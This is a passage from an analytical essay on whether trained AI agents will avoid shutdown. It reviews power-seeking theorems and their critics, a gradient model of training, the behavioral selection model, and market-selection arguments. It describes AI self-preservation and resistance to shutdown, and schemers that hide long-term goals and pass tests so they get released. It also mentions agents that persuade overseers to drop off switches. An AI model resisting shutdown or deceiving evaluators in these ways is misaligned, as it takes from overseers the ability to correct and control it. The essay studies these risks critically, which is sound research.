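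Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to connect their theorem with training, where the setting is now the reward that developers specify and the result is the trained agent's behaviour. DQN, an early algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no change of reward could retarget it to the rooms beyond. An agent that explored better could find a key in the first room and a sword further on. It would stay in the first room if the key earned more reward, but leave if developers swapped the two rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods are generally easier to retarget, and that most reward settings will therefore eventually produce agents that seek power.

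They list exceptions, including agents whose decisions are not retargetable. For example, developers might train an agent to accept shutdown whatever its task. They could still retarget it among thousands of tasks, but it would behave like the last rule in the table whenever someone tried to switch it off.

### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that has finished reinforcement learning and faces a new situation where it can shut down or continue. They assume it has learned a goal consistent with its training rewards. Many goals fit those rewards, because the rewards don't determine the value of states the agent never visited. If shutdown and another state are both new to the agent, we can swap their values without changing any reward it received in training.

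They assume that the agent can return to the other state repeatedly but can enter shutdown only once, and that the discount rate γ is high, so the agent cares a great deal about later rewards. With γ = 0.99, one point at every step is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100 points in total. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 points in total and the other state is worth 0.05 points per step, or 5 in total. The agent prefers shutdown. If the two values are swapped, shutdown is worth 0.05 points and the other state is worth 10 points per step, or 1,000 in total, so the agent prefers to continue. If each further step subtracted points instead of adding them, the same arithmetic would favour stopping.

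This result suggests how an agent that never encountered a shutdown in training might still avoid one. If the developers had included shutdowns in training and set the reward for them, swapping that reward would change the training record, and the argument would not apply.

Knowing how many goals are consistent with training isn't enough to predict how often training produces each one. Biologists face the same difficulty with mutations. In Horton and colleagues' bacteria, one of the mutations that could restore swimming arose far more readily than the others, so merely counting them would have led to a very poor prediction. A training algorithm might similarly favour a few of the available goals, and these might or might not give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

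### Thorstad's Dreamland

Thorstad objects that a designer could easily reverse this result. In what he calls the Dreamland Problem, the designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it.

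A defender could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then developers would have an easy way to contain them. The defender could instead say that an intelligent agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but thinks it gives up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

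The small example has the same weakness. If we divide "off" into three outcomes, in which the machine's indicator light is red, green or blue, and leave three end states for staying on, each side has the best outcome half the time. A defender can fairly reply that hardly any goal depends on the colour of the light, so the values of the three "off" outcomes aren't independent. But then we also have to decide which differences among the other end states matter to the agent, which requires knowing something about its goals.

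Thorstad's other main objection is that we can't predict what an agent will do by rearranging its values. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, even if most rearrangements of those numbers would have made it resist. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and doesn't believe he could easily have had the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that would have him commit a crime, but doesn't make him much more likely to commit one.

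Krakovna and Kramar's result is the best available reply, because it identifies goals that an agent could have learned from the same rewards. Thorstad concentrates on the earlier theorem of Turner and colleagues, which does not model training. He also argues that broad training leaves fewer gaps of this kind. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This answer is weak evidence of how a model would act as an agent, but it suggests that training on human text can settle questions that no explicit reward covered.

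### Gallow's weaker biases

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. Sia can care about how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself, so she might prefer not to interrupt her work to gather resources. Gallow proves that, for any two complete courses of action, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. In a single decision among three options, she has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing any given one.

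Gallow still finds three biases. One is that Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected value is an average over its possible outcomes, so it is less often extreme than the value of a single outcome. An act with predictable results is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst.

In many cases, she is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose that changing them would commit her to one outcome, while keeping them would let her choose the better of two others. If her desires for the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping her present desires is best two times out of three, as in the small example with *k* = 2.

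Finally, she favours choices that lead to more choices. If someone offers her a different prize each day until she takes one, she will probably wait on the first day, because only one of her possible plans involves taking the first prize.

None of these is a bias towards survival itself. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices. Someone who knew only that agents tend to keep their options open would wrongly expect her to protect her life.

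A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that comparing two complete plans misses the point of instrumental convergence. In the small example with *k* = 3, switching off beats each particular end state half the time but beats all three only a quarter of the time. The commenter described an agent with a million steps ahead of it that could begin by improving its technology. Any two complete plans might be equally likely to win a direct comparison, even if nearly all the best plans began with that improvement.

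Gallow answered that two biases would compete in this case, since more plans might begin with the improvement but their results would be less predictable. The commenter replied that the improvement would still be useful if the environment were fully predictable and the number of actions stayed fixed. The commenter is right that the result about pairs of plans doesn't refute instrumental convergence. But Gallow's examples show that the bias depends on the decision the agent faces, so a general thesis about survival needs some account of which decisions real agents will face.

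### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney defends part of the thesis without counting end states. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability for every possible outcome. One position gives more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and at least one more. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, since it can no longer influence anything. If a surviving agent could produce that same lottery by doing nothing, survival never leaves it with worse options and usually gives it better ones. Dividing the off state into many similar states does not affect this argument.

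Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the position with more power in this sense. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the position with the larger set, even if doing so carries a small enough risk of a bad outcome.

Gallow objected that power an agent can get without giving anything up is useful only in the trivial sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney grants that the proofs are elementary, but thinks the results are interesting because the agent is willing to take risks for power.

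Tarsney's argument assumes that the agent could stay on and do nothing without changing the outcome. This is plausible if the danger is an accident, but much less plausible if an operator has told the agent to shut down, because staying on would be disobedience and the operator may react. If the agent cares about following instructions, shutting down also gives it something that staying on does not. The argument therefore gives weaker support to the claim that agents will resist an operator than to the claim that they will avoid being destroyed by accident.

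Tarsney also doubts that the results will predict much, because real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. For example, an agent might choose between two positions, each with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the rest equally good prefers the first position, because it can rule out the terrible one. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent to the rest prefers the second, because its chance of success is ½ instead of ⅓. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no ranking of every position by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals.

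The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless it already expected a very good result or stood to lose a lot by trying. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be much less useful for predicting what agents will do in a world where many powerful agents constrain one another.

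### From useful to pursued

A proof that staying on would help with nearly every goal would support what Thorstad calls Goal Realization, but not yet Goal Pursuit, which also requires the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. Gallow makes a similar distinction, noting that a billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, though few try to become billionaires. In the small example, a penalty of 0.3 for staying on was enough to make switching off the more likely choice.

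Defenders sometimes reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources or protect itself with only minor drawbacks. Gallow objects that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are minor is assuming something about the agent's desires. The defenders' reply is reasonable for effort and the risk of failure, which often fall as ability increases. It doesn't work for an agent that minds deceiving its operator, because being better at deception wouldn't make it mind less.

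Thorstad adds a much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that many agents would pursue some means far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. He objects that Turner and colleagues need an argument for this claim but offer theorems about shutdown instead. This is a serious objection to a forecast of catastrophe, but it matters less for self-preservation, because an agent can protect itself without any wish to control the world. For example, it might delay its operator by a minute to finish a delivery.

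Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that safety depends on the goals AI systems will actually have, which may not be typical of possible goals because human intentions, technical limits and training data will constrain them. They make the same criticism of Gallow, whose doubts about convergence also rest on desires drawn at random. Tarsney partly anticipates this point, accepting that future agents might predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

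Defenders can still try to show that training favours the dangerous goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with goals its developers didn't intend might behave well because it expects supervisors to penalise anything else. This behaviour would earn high rewards, so training would reinforce the goals behind it. After its release, the agent could pursue power more openly. This argument addresses the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, but it assumes an agent that already has such goals and understands its situation.

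### Fourie's imposed ends

Fourie reaches a similar view of self-preservation through Aristotle, who held that natural things contain their own principle of change and artefacts do not. An acorn grows into an oak because of what it is. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, but nothing about wood directs it towards being slept on. People impose that end when they make and use the bed. Fourie treats AI systems, however elaborate their internal workings, as artefacts whose ends come from design, training and deployment.

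Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity explains how an imposed end can still have predictable consequences. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams, suitably arranged. Similarly, if an AI system is to pursue an end over a long period while someone might switch it off, it may need to stay on to succeed. Self-preservation is necessary only for that end, and a shorter task might not require it.

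Fourie also allows that self-protective behaviour can arise by accident. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to market to buy vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays him a debt. Training data, a user's request and system design might similarly combine to produce behaviour that the end didn't require and nobody planned. Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals, for example by shortening planning horizons, and should not expect to eliminate them all as if they were faults in a program.

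Fourie's account explicitly rejects an inner principle of self-preservation, so it can't be accused of positing a force. But an agent doesn't acquire self-preservation just because it needs it to succeed. A bed has to be fairly level for anyone to sleep on it, but it is level only if a carpenter makes it so. An AI system with a long task might fail to protect itself because it doesn't understand the threat or because its training taught it to accept shutdown. The account explains why self-preservation would be useful, but leaves open how often training will produce it.

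### A tendency among goals

The theorems do not posit a force either. Turner and Tadepalli state that their "tendency" holds across the settings of a decision procedure, and each agent has only one setting. Most whole numbers from 1 to 100 have two digits, but no number tends to gain a second digit. Similarly, most rearrangements of a reward function can favour staying on without any agent being drawn towards it. Inferring "advanced AI tends to stay on" from "most goals favour staying on" treats a fact about a collection of goals as a disposition of each agent, without explaining what produces that disposition.

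Within the limits of their assumptions, the theorems support the reason claim and show that it doesn't depend on an inner force. They don't establish the training claim, because they leave out which goals and habits training tends to produce and how the rewards then change them. We need to know both to predict how many trained agents will avoid shutdown.

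## How training and competition could select for self-preservation

A mathematical model with one parameter is enough to show when training makes an agent more or less likely to avoid shutdown. After training, companies and customers choose which systems to copy, buy and keep running, and those choices can affect shutdown avoidance differently than training did.

### One behaviour under training

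In the simulated warehouse, suppose an operator tries to switch the agent off once in each run. The agent avoids shutdown with probability *p* and otherwise complies. Training adjusts one parameter, *t*, and the logistic function converts it into a probability:

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ)

When *t* is 0, the agent avoids shutdown half the time. Raising *t* brings *p* closer to 1 and lowering it brings *p* closer to 0, but *p* never reaches either.

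A completed run earns a reward of 1. If the agent complies, it loses this reward with probability *q*, so it earns 1 − *q* on average. If it avoids shutdown, it keeps the reward but pays a cost *c*, which might represent lost time or a penalty. Its expected reward is therefore:

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

The gradient is the rate at which expected reward rises as *t* increases, and the training algorithm changes *t* in proportion to it. A small increase in *p* changes the expected reward by *q* − *c* times that increase. A small increase in *t* raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. Multiplying the two gives:

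gradient = *p*(1 − *p*)(*q* − *c*)

| *p* | *q* | *c* | Gradient | Effect on avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | More common |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.075 | Rarer |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.002 | More common, but slowly |

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) measures variation, which is largest when the agent avoids shutdown half the time and close to zero when it nearly always does the same thing. The factor *q* − *c*, the difference in reward between avoiding and complying, measures selection. The new value of *t* retains the result for the next run. Fisher's fundamental theorem is a close parallel in biology, which *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* summarises as the rule that the rate of adaptation is proportional to variation.

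A rare behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first, even if it greatly increases reward. If each update adds the gradient to *t*, raising *p* from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes about 540 updates when *q* is 0.2 and avoidance itself does not reduce reward. Starting from 10 per cent, it takes fewer than 70. A model could start with a higher *p* if it had learned a readiness to avoid shutdown from human text.

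The direction reverses when *c* exceeds *q*. Developers can do this by giving interrupted runs full reward, which makes *q* zero, or by penalising avoidance. In an essay for Human Progress, Maarten Boudry suggests setting an agent's reward to zero if it resists shutdown at all. In the model this makes *c* equal to 1, so avoidance should decline. But developers can penalise only the resistance they detect. If they detect it with probability *d*, an agent that avoids shutdown loses *d* on average, and avoidance still spreads if *d* is less than *q*. With *q* at 0.2, developers would have to detect more than one attempt in five to make avoidance decline.

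When *q* and *c* are both zero, this reward selects for neither behaviour. Chance differences between runs might still move *t* a little, much as the frequency of a neutral gene drifts. In a real network, the same parameters affect many behaviours, so training that makes an agent more persistent with jammed doors might also make it more persistent with operators, even if operators never reduced its reward.

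### Learned avoidance and general planning

The parameter *t* stands for whatever makes the agent more or less likely to avoid shutdown, and the model doesn't specify what that is. Training might reinforce avoidance itself (trait selection), as when an agent learns to back away from approaching operators. Training might instead reinforce a general ability to predict the results of actions and choose those that complete the task (planner selection). An agent with this ability could work out that a shutdown would interfere with the task.

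Suppose developers train an agent in a thousand simulated warehouses with blocked aisles, flat batteries and locked doors, but never switch it off during a run. Training strengthens whatever helps the agent foresee and get round obstacles. Later, in a real warehouse, it reads a message saying that the operator will shut it down at noon, when it will still have ten parcels to deliver. It may treat the shutdown as another obstacle and look for a way to prevent it. This behaviour would result from the planning that training rewarded, even though the agent was never rewarded for avoiding shutdown.

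Planner selection supplies the missing step in explaining why an agent that never encountered a shutdown in training might avoid one. It also meets Mayr's demands. The agent already has a planner and a goal, and its present prediction about noon causes its behaviour, so the explanation doesn't appeal to a future benefit. The goal of delivering parcels belongs to the agent, not to its training history. Researchers can look for the planner without observing any avoidance, by giving the agent unfamiliar problems unrelated to shutdown.

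More conditions have to hold than in trait selection, however. The agent must understand what shutdown would do, have some way to prevent it, and care about a result that shutdown threatens. It must also lack a stronger reason to comply. The two explanations therefore lead to different predictions:

| Test | Trait selection | Planner selection |
|---|---|---|
| Training includes no shutdowns | Training gives avoidance no direct boost | Avoidance can appear at the first threat the agent understands |
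| The threat takes a new form, such as a written notice | The learned response probably fails | The agent can still respond |
| Switching off would help, by letting an overheated motor cool | The agent still avoids it | The agent accepts it or even seeks it |
| Another robot will finish the deliveries | The agent still avoids shutdown | The agent has no task-related reason to avoid it |

A real agent could combine the two. If its plans often involve evading the operator and this earns reward, training updates may turn evasion into a habit that no longer depends on those plans.

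Training might also produce a planner that has staying on as a goal in itself. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, which discusses an imagined future system called Agent-3, treats convergent goals such as power and resources as a kind of proxy. A proxy here is a goal that accompanied reward in training and that the agent keeps pursuing where it no longer brings reward. An agent with staying on as a proxy goal could respond to a written notice, as a planner would, but it would still resist being switched off after another robot had taken over its deliveries. Testing how an agent copes with a new kind of switch would not, alone, distinguish this agent from one that cares about parcels.

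### Motives that earn the same reward

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner, who had led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argued that reward "chisels" patterns of thought into an agent, each active in particular contexts. This challenged the common assumption that an agent trained by reinforcement would want reward. For example, reward might strengthen a circuit that makes a cleaning robot reach for rubbish near the centre of its view. That circuit would represent rubbish and an arm movement, not reward.

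Turner's argument shows that wanting reward isn't the only possible result of training, but it doesn't establish which patterns to expect. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) provides a method for comparing the candidates. It defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the AI that influences the AI's actions. Training selects a pattern when training increases the pattern's influence. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. To judge how strongly training selects a motivation, an investigator traces the effects of those actions, including any reward, and judges how much they increase the motivation's influence in the finished system.

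In their example, a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for a score from a second network that judges its work. Wanting to write correct code isn't enough for the highest reward, because some of the tests are wrong and the agent could gain by passing those too. Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that could bring the maximum. In the warehouse, they would look like this:

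- A reward-seeker delivers parcels because deliveries raise its score. Shutdown during a run may cost it points. It has less reason to resist a shutdown after the run ends, unless it expects another chance to earn reward.
- A schemer wants something it can get only after its release, such as control of as many warehouses as possible in twenty years. It delivers parcels so that the developers will release it. Shutdown or retraining could ruin its plan, so it has a reason to avoid both and to hide its goal.
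- A kludge is a collection of narrower motives and habits that together earn full reward. It might include a rule about keeping away from operators, or it might contain nothing relevant to shutdown.

If all three deliver the same parcels in training, the reward can't distinguish them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, stresses that different motives behind identical training behaviour can lead to radically different outcomes after release. The gradient model has the same limit. It shows whether training favours avoidance, but two agents with the same *p* may avoid shutdown for reasons that produce opposite behaviour in a new situation.

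Mallen and Shlegeris therefore combine selection with what they call implicit priors, meaning anything besides the rewarded behaviour that makes a pattern more or less likely. Pretraining is one source of these priors, and simplicity is another, since one general motive may take fewer parameters than many special rules. Speed may instead favour the special rules, because they save the agent from reasoning about its distant goal every time. There are also many more long-term goals that would lead to scheming than ways of wanting reward, but, as with the theorems, counting goals doesn't show how often training produces them.

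If an agent keeps meeting new tasks and can work out what each one rewards, updates will strengthen a general motive that applies to all of them. An agent trained on only a few reward rules may instead need just a separate habit for each. Researchers can use this difference to test for planner selection, which should make agents from varied training adapt to unfamiliar shutdown threats more often than agents that practised the same few tasks.

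Mallen and Shlegeris also distinguish convergent goals that help produce reward, such as gathering resources during a coding task, from those that become useful only because the system has survived selection, such as gaining power after release. Staying on can be either kind of goal. When a shutdown would interrupt a rewarded run, avoiding it helps cause the reward, and the gradient model applies. But a schemer whose goal is to remain in service for years behaves well in training because of what it expects to do later, so changing *q* for shutdowns during runs may not affect its motive at all.

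Developers select again after training, when they test a system and decide whether to release it. They might test it by offering high reward for plainly harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, whereas a schemer would decline in order to be released. Testing could therefore remove many unwanted systems and still leave the ones best at passing tests. This explains how competent schemers could survive selection, but not how they acquired long-term goals.

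The central principle, that patterns spread if they lead to behaviour that makes them spread, is nearly empty until an investigator specifies what causes reward and which patterns training can reach. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the definition of a motivation can fit any behaviour, since one can always credit an agent with a motive to do exactly what it did. They welcome this flexibility because it lets them treat habits and goals within one framework. But it also leaves motives open to Allport's complaint about inner traits, that they restate behaviour without explaining it.

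They also don't expect training to always find the most highly rewarded behaviour. An agent might try a crude form of cheating early on, receive a penalty, and never try a subtler form that would have been rewarded. In the gradient model, this corresponds to a value of *p* so close to zero that further training hardly changes it. The order in which an agent encounters rewards and penalties can therefore affect its final behaviour, which a diagram of what earns reward would not show.

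### Competition among whole systems

A company that sells an agent may discontinue one version and make a million copies of another. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that such choices already satisfy Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Systems differ because users adapt them to different jobs. Developers retain successful features when they modify an earlier system, reuse its training data or imitate a competitor. Features can pass from one product to another without anything resembling parents and offspring. Microsoft, for example, retired Internet Explorer in 2022 and now promotes Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

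Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents with weak constraints. An agent that only tries not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, and will sometimes do better. He also expects many agents to protect themselves. Agents might persuade their overseers that having an accessible off switch makes an agent less reliable, or become so involved in running a power grid that nobody dares to remove them.

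Whether such agents would spread depends on what customers notice and care about. Suppose 1 per cent of the copies of an agent avoid shutdown, and so complete 10 per cent more work than the others. If customers order new copies in proportion to the work done, the ratio of avoiders to compliers grows by a factor of 1.1 with each round of orders, and avoiders make up half the population after about 48 rounds. But if customers discover and discard a fifth of the avoiders in each round, the factor becomes 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the avoiders gradually disappear. Their share shrinks whenever customers discard more than about one avoider in eleven per round. Hendrycks's argument is therefore most convincing where customers can easily see the extra work but not the avoidance.

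In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had language models compete in populations of twenty agents. The agents all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. In each of 25 rounds, the agents answered an arithmetic question with five-digit numbers. They began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one with a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

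In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent lost money on average if it was right less than 80 per cent of the time. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but each token of output (a short piece of text) cost one unit. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version, replacing two random agents each round with reworded copies of randomly chosen agents. They repeated each version ten times.

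| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Similar populations changed in opposite directions in the two markets, as a selection-based explanation predicts. In the neutral version, which tested for biased variation, the increases were not statistically significant, but they suggest that rewording itself may have tended to produce more careful prompts. By comparing the market changes with the neutral results, Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute three of the four to selection, but not the rise in token use when mistakes were costly.

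The fall in accuracy shows that selection can change a trait nobody rewards or penalises. Agents that wrote less saved money but also made more mistakes. Avoidance of shutdown could spread in the same way if it tended to accompany persistence or some other trait that customers wanted. The fact that nobody rewarded avoidance would then be weaker evidence that selection didn't produce it.

The experiment also shows that competition to survive need not produce self-preservation as a distinct behaviour. The market removed bankrupt agents, but the prompts that lasted in the token market contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". Nobody told the agents about the market or gave them feedback, and they could not block their own removal, so the experiment tested selection of traits without planning. Selection preserved the habits that kept agents solvent. To test whether competition favours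 avoiding shutdown, an experiment would have to let agents avoid it and vary the cost of doing so.

### The comparison with domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that we should therefore expect selfish systems. Dogs vary, inherit their traits and leave different numbers of offspring, yet people have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient. A dog that attacks people may be killed or prevented from breeding. Domestication depends on who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to develop and release.

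They think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". His conditions cover any process in which some inherited variants do better, including deliberate breeding, but his examples of selfishness come mostly from wild animals, where nobody chooses which ones breed. This is a good objection to the general inference from selection to selfishness. When people can select for the opposite trait, anyone arguing that selection will produce self-preservation has to describe what people will choose, as well as point out that some systems will outlast others.

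Boudry and Friederich also place AI on several of the dimensions that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith uses to compare evolving populations. Companies borrow improvements from one another, so AI lineages mix more than most animal lineages do. Engineers can also make large changes at once and foresee some of the effects. Both features make AI evolution less like the textbook case, but the direction of selection matters more than how much lineages mix, because companies could share features that make shutdown either easier or harder.

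Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might select AI weapons for lethality. Market competition could also have results that no company intends. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made aviation safer, because passengers and regulators punished dangerous airlines. For instance, Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

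The comparison works best for faults that customers can see. A plane crash is public, whereas an agent's readiness to avoid shutdown may not show until someone tries to switch it off. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI systems are harder to understand than aeroplanes, but answer that farmers bred crops successfully long before anyone knew about DNA. However, they also mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous, which illustrates the problem of correlated traits, where breeders who select for one trait can also get another they would have rejected.

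Boudry and Friederich consider it circular to object that a selfish AI might pretend to be tame until its release, since an agent would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. They are right that deception can't be the original source of selfishness. But Mallen and Shlegeris's schemer needs a long-term goal, which needn't concern its own survival. If training on long tasks produced such a goal, the agent could acquire a reason to protect itself without generations of competition for survival. Boudry and Friederich set this kind of argument aside because their paper is about natural selection, not instrumental convergence.

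In his essay for Human Progress, Boudry observes that a chess program never resists being unplugged, although it can't deliver checkmate without power, because its goal is confined to the game. This is a fair counterexample to the idea that any goal leads to self-preservation. It isn't evidence against planner selection, because the program's calculations cover only moves on a board, not the plug or any action that could protect it. A better comparison would be an agent that runs a company's computers and can read about its own shutdown. Boudry recommends giving such agents goals that apply only while they are running and that remain subject to further instructions. That would remove their reason to resist shutdown if they acquired those goals, but Mallen and Shlegeris's analysis shows that good behaviour in training is not enough to establish that they have.

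Biologists and AI researchers have since argued about how long people will keep control of copying. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that their breeder scenarios are what he and Friederich call domestication. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous, but thinks they exaggerate how close it is. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying affordable protection against serious harm. The principle may be a good reason to act, but it isn't evidence about which traits current selection favours.

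Their more important argument, as TechRadar reports it, is that imperfect control of reproduction will select for the ability to escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. For this to happen, some systems must escape because of a trait that their copies inherit, and the copies must keep running. The trait won't spread if a company deletes every escaped copy, or if escapes depend only on a careless employee. If both conditions hold, ordinary selection could favour avoiding shutdown even though every developer was trying to breed compliant systems.

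The form of inheritance affects how quickly self-preservation could spread. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three kinds of evolution: Darwinian, in which inherited behaviours stay fixed and the better ones spread; Lamarckian, which also draws on learning; and evolution that the agents direct themselves. Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out very rare. When learning is effective enough, agents that search for their own improvements adapt fastest. Boudry and Friederich argue that a self-improving AI that plans its successors isn't subject to blind selection. The result then depends on what the AI is trying to improve, so we can infer little about self-preservation from the speed of adaptation alone.

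Even open competition might not favour purely self-directed systems. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations of people and AI systems, and finds conditions under which selection favours a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour. It explains this by long-run growth in a risky environment. As an illustration, suppose copies that cooperate with people triple in good years but shrink to a fifth in bad ones, while self-directed copies do the reverse. If good and bad years alternate, either type alone shrinks to three-fifths of its size every two years, while a lineage that keeps half its copies of each type grows by 60 per cent every year. Which behaviour spreads depends on how often conditions change, and neither has a built-in advantage.

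Heylighen, much like Boudry and Friederich, holds that developers select models for usefulness, and he supports this view with a comparison from biology. Animals have evolved substitutes for natural selection, such as a dislike of bitter tastes that makes them spit out poison before it kills them. He calls these substitutes "vicarious selectors" and considers reinforcement learning another example, since it discards unhelpful responses before customers can reject the product. If training and the market both reward usefulness, there is no reason to assume a separate drive for survival. However, this argument does not rule out cases like the warehouse agent, whose reward rule scores it as more useful when it dodges the operator.

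Heylighen also argues that no agent could pursue convergent goals as thoroughly as the theory supposes. An agent that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, earthquakes and endless other possibilities, as well as the ways its solutions might interfere with each other. This is a reasonable objection to the idea of a perfect optimiser, but a planner with limited abilities doesn't need a complete list. Heylighen's own example of an impossible search is chess, which has too many sequences of moves to examine, yet programs play it better than people by concentrating on a few. An agent could likewise overlook many obstacles and still notice that an operator is about to switch it off.

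### A claimed attractor

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published on the discussion forum LessWrong in April 2026, argues against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the view that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. The essay accepts that an intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but predicts that under open competition such agents would lose to agents that value intelligence itself. Following the philosopher Nick Land, it describes self-preservation and acquiring resources as "attractors rather than mere instruments", and says that the process has a direction, "a telos".

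This vocabulary is very close to that of orthogenesis, but the essay also appeals to selection, so we should check whether it supplies the parts that a selection-based explanation needs. One part is a population, which the essay describes as agents that "arise, persist, self-improve, and compete in rich environments". That description leaves open how many agents there are, what they compete for, and whether people control their copying. It arguably covers both a few companies' products under strict supervision and a million programs copying themselves across the internet, and selection could favour opposite traits in those two populations.

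The essay is no clearer about inheritance. It sometimes describes a single agent changing its own goals as it reflects, and sometimes rival agents displacing one another. It suggests that human curiosity about the next valley grew into an interest in the whole universe. But a person developing new interests is different from curious people leaving more descendants. To connect the two, the essay would need to explain how one agent's changed goals reach later agents and why they make those agents more numerous or influential. Mallen and Shlegeris describe one way a means could become an end within training. If a schemer only ever needs to earn reward, the circuits for its original goal may wither. In their example, though, the agent ends up wanting reward, not greater intelligence.

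The essay says that an agent with the goal of making paperclips has a burden that a rival valuing intelligence directly avoids. The paperclip agent must keep track of what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and must reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but undermine that goal. The essay doesn't estimate how large this burden is, and a small one might take a very long time to matter. Suppose both agents start with equal resources, and the burden means the paperclip agent doubles its resources 99 times while the rival doubles them 100 times. The rival has then multiplied its original resources by about 10³⁰ but has only twice as much as the paperclip agent. The rival may also be at a disadvantage if it keeps investing in intelligence when making more copies of itself would help it grow faster.

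A commenter raised this possibility with the example of ants, which are highly successful without being very intelligent. Small programs that copy themselves using few resources and take useful features from competitors might do better than a few brilliant agents. Someone replied in the same discussion that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. That is plausible for ants and people, but it doesn't show that intelligence wins in every environment. The essay also concedes that a single agent with a simple goal might defeat its rivals early and prevent further competition, although it says the agent would probably need more intelligence to stay in control.

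The essay lists results that would count against it, which an appeal to Nägeli's perfecting principle does not. One is that agents seeking intelligence routinely lose to agents with narrow, rigid goals in complex environments. An experimenter could test this with populations like those of Pilgrim and colleagues by instructing some agents to improve their general abilities, giving others a narrow task, and then varying the prices of computation and copying. If the narrow agents won whenever copying was cheap, the direction of change would depend on the price of copying, and intelligence would not be a general attractor.

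## Experiments that vary the training

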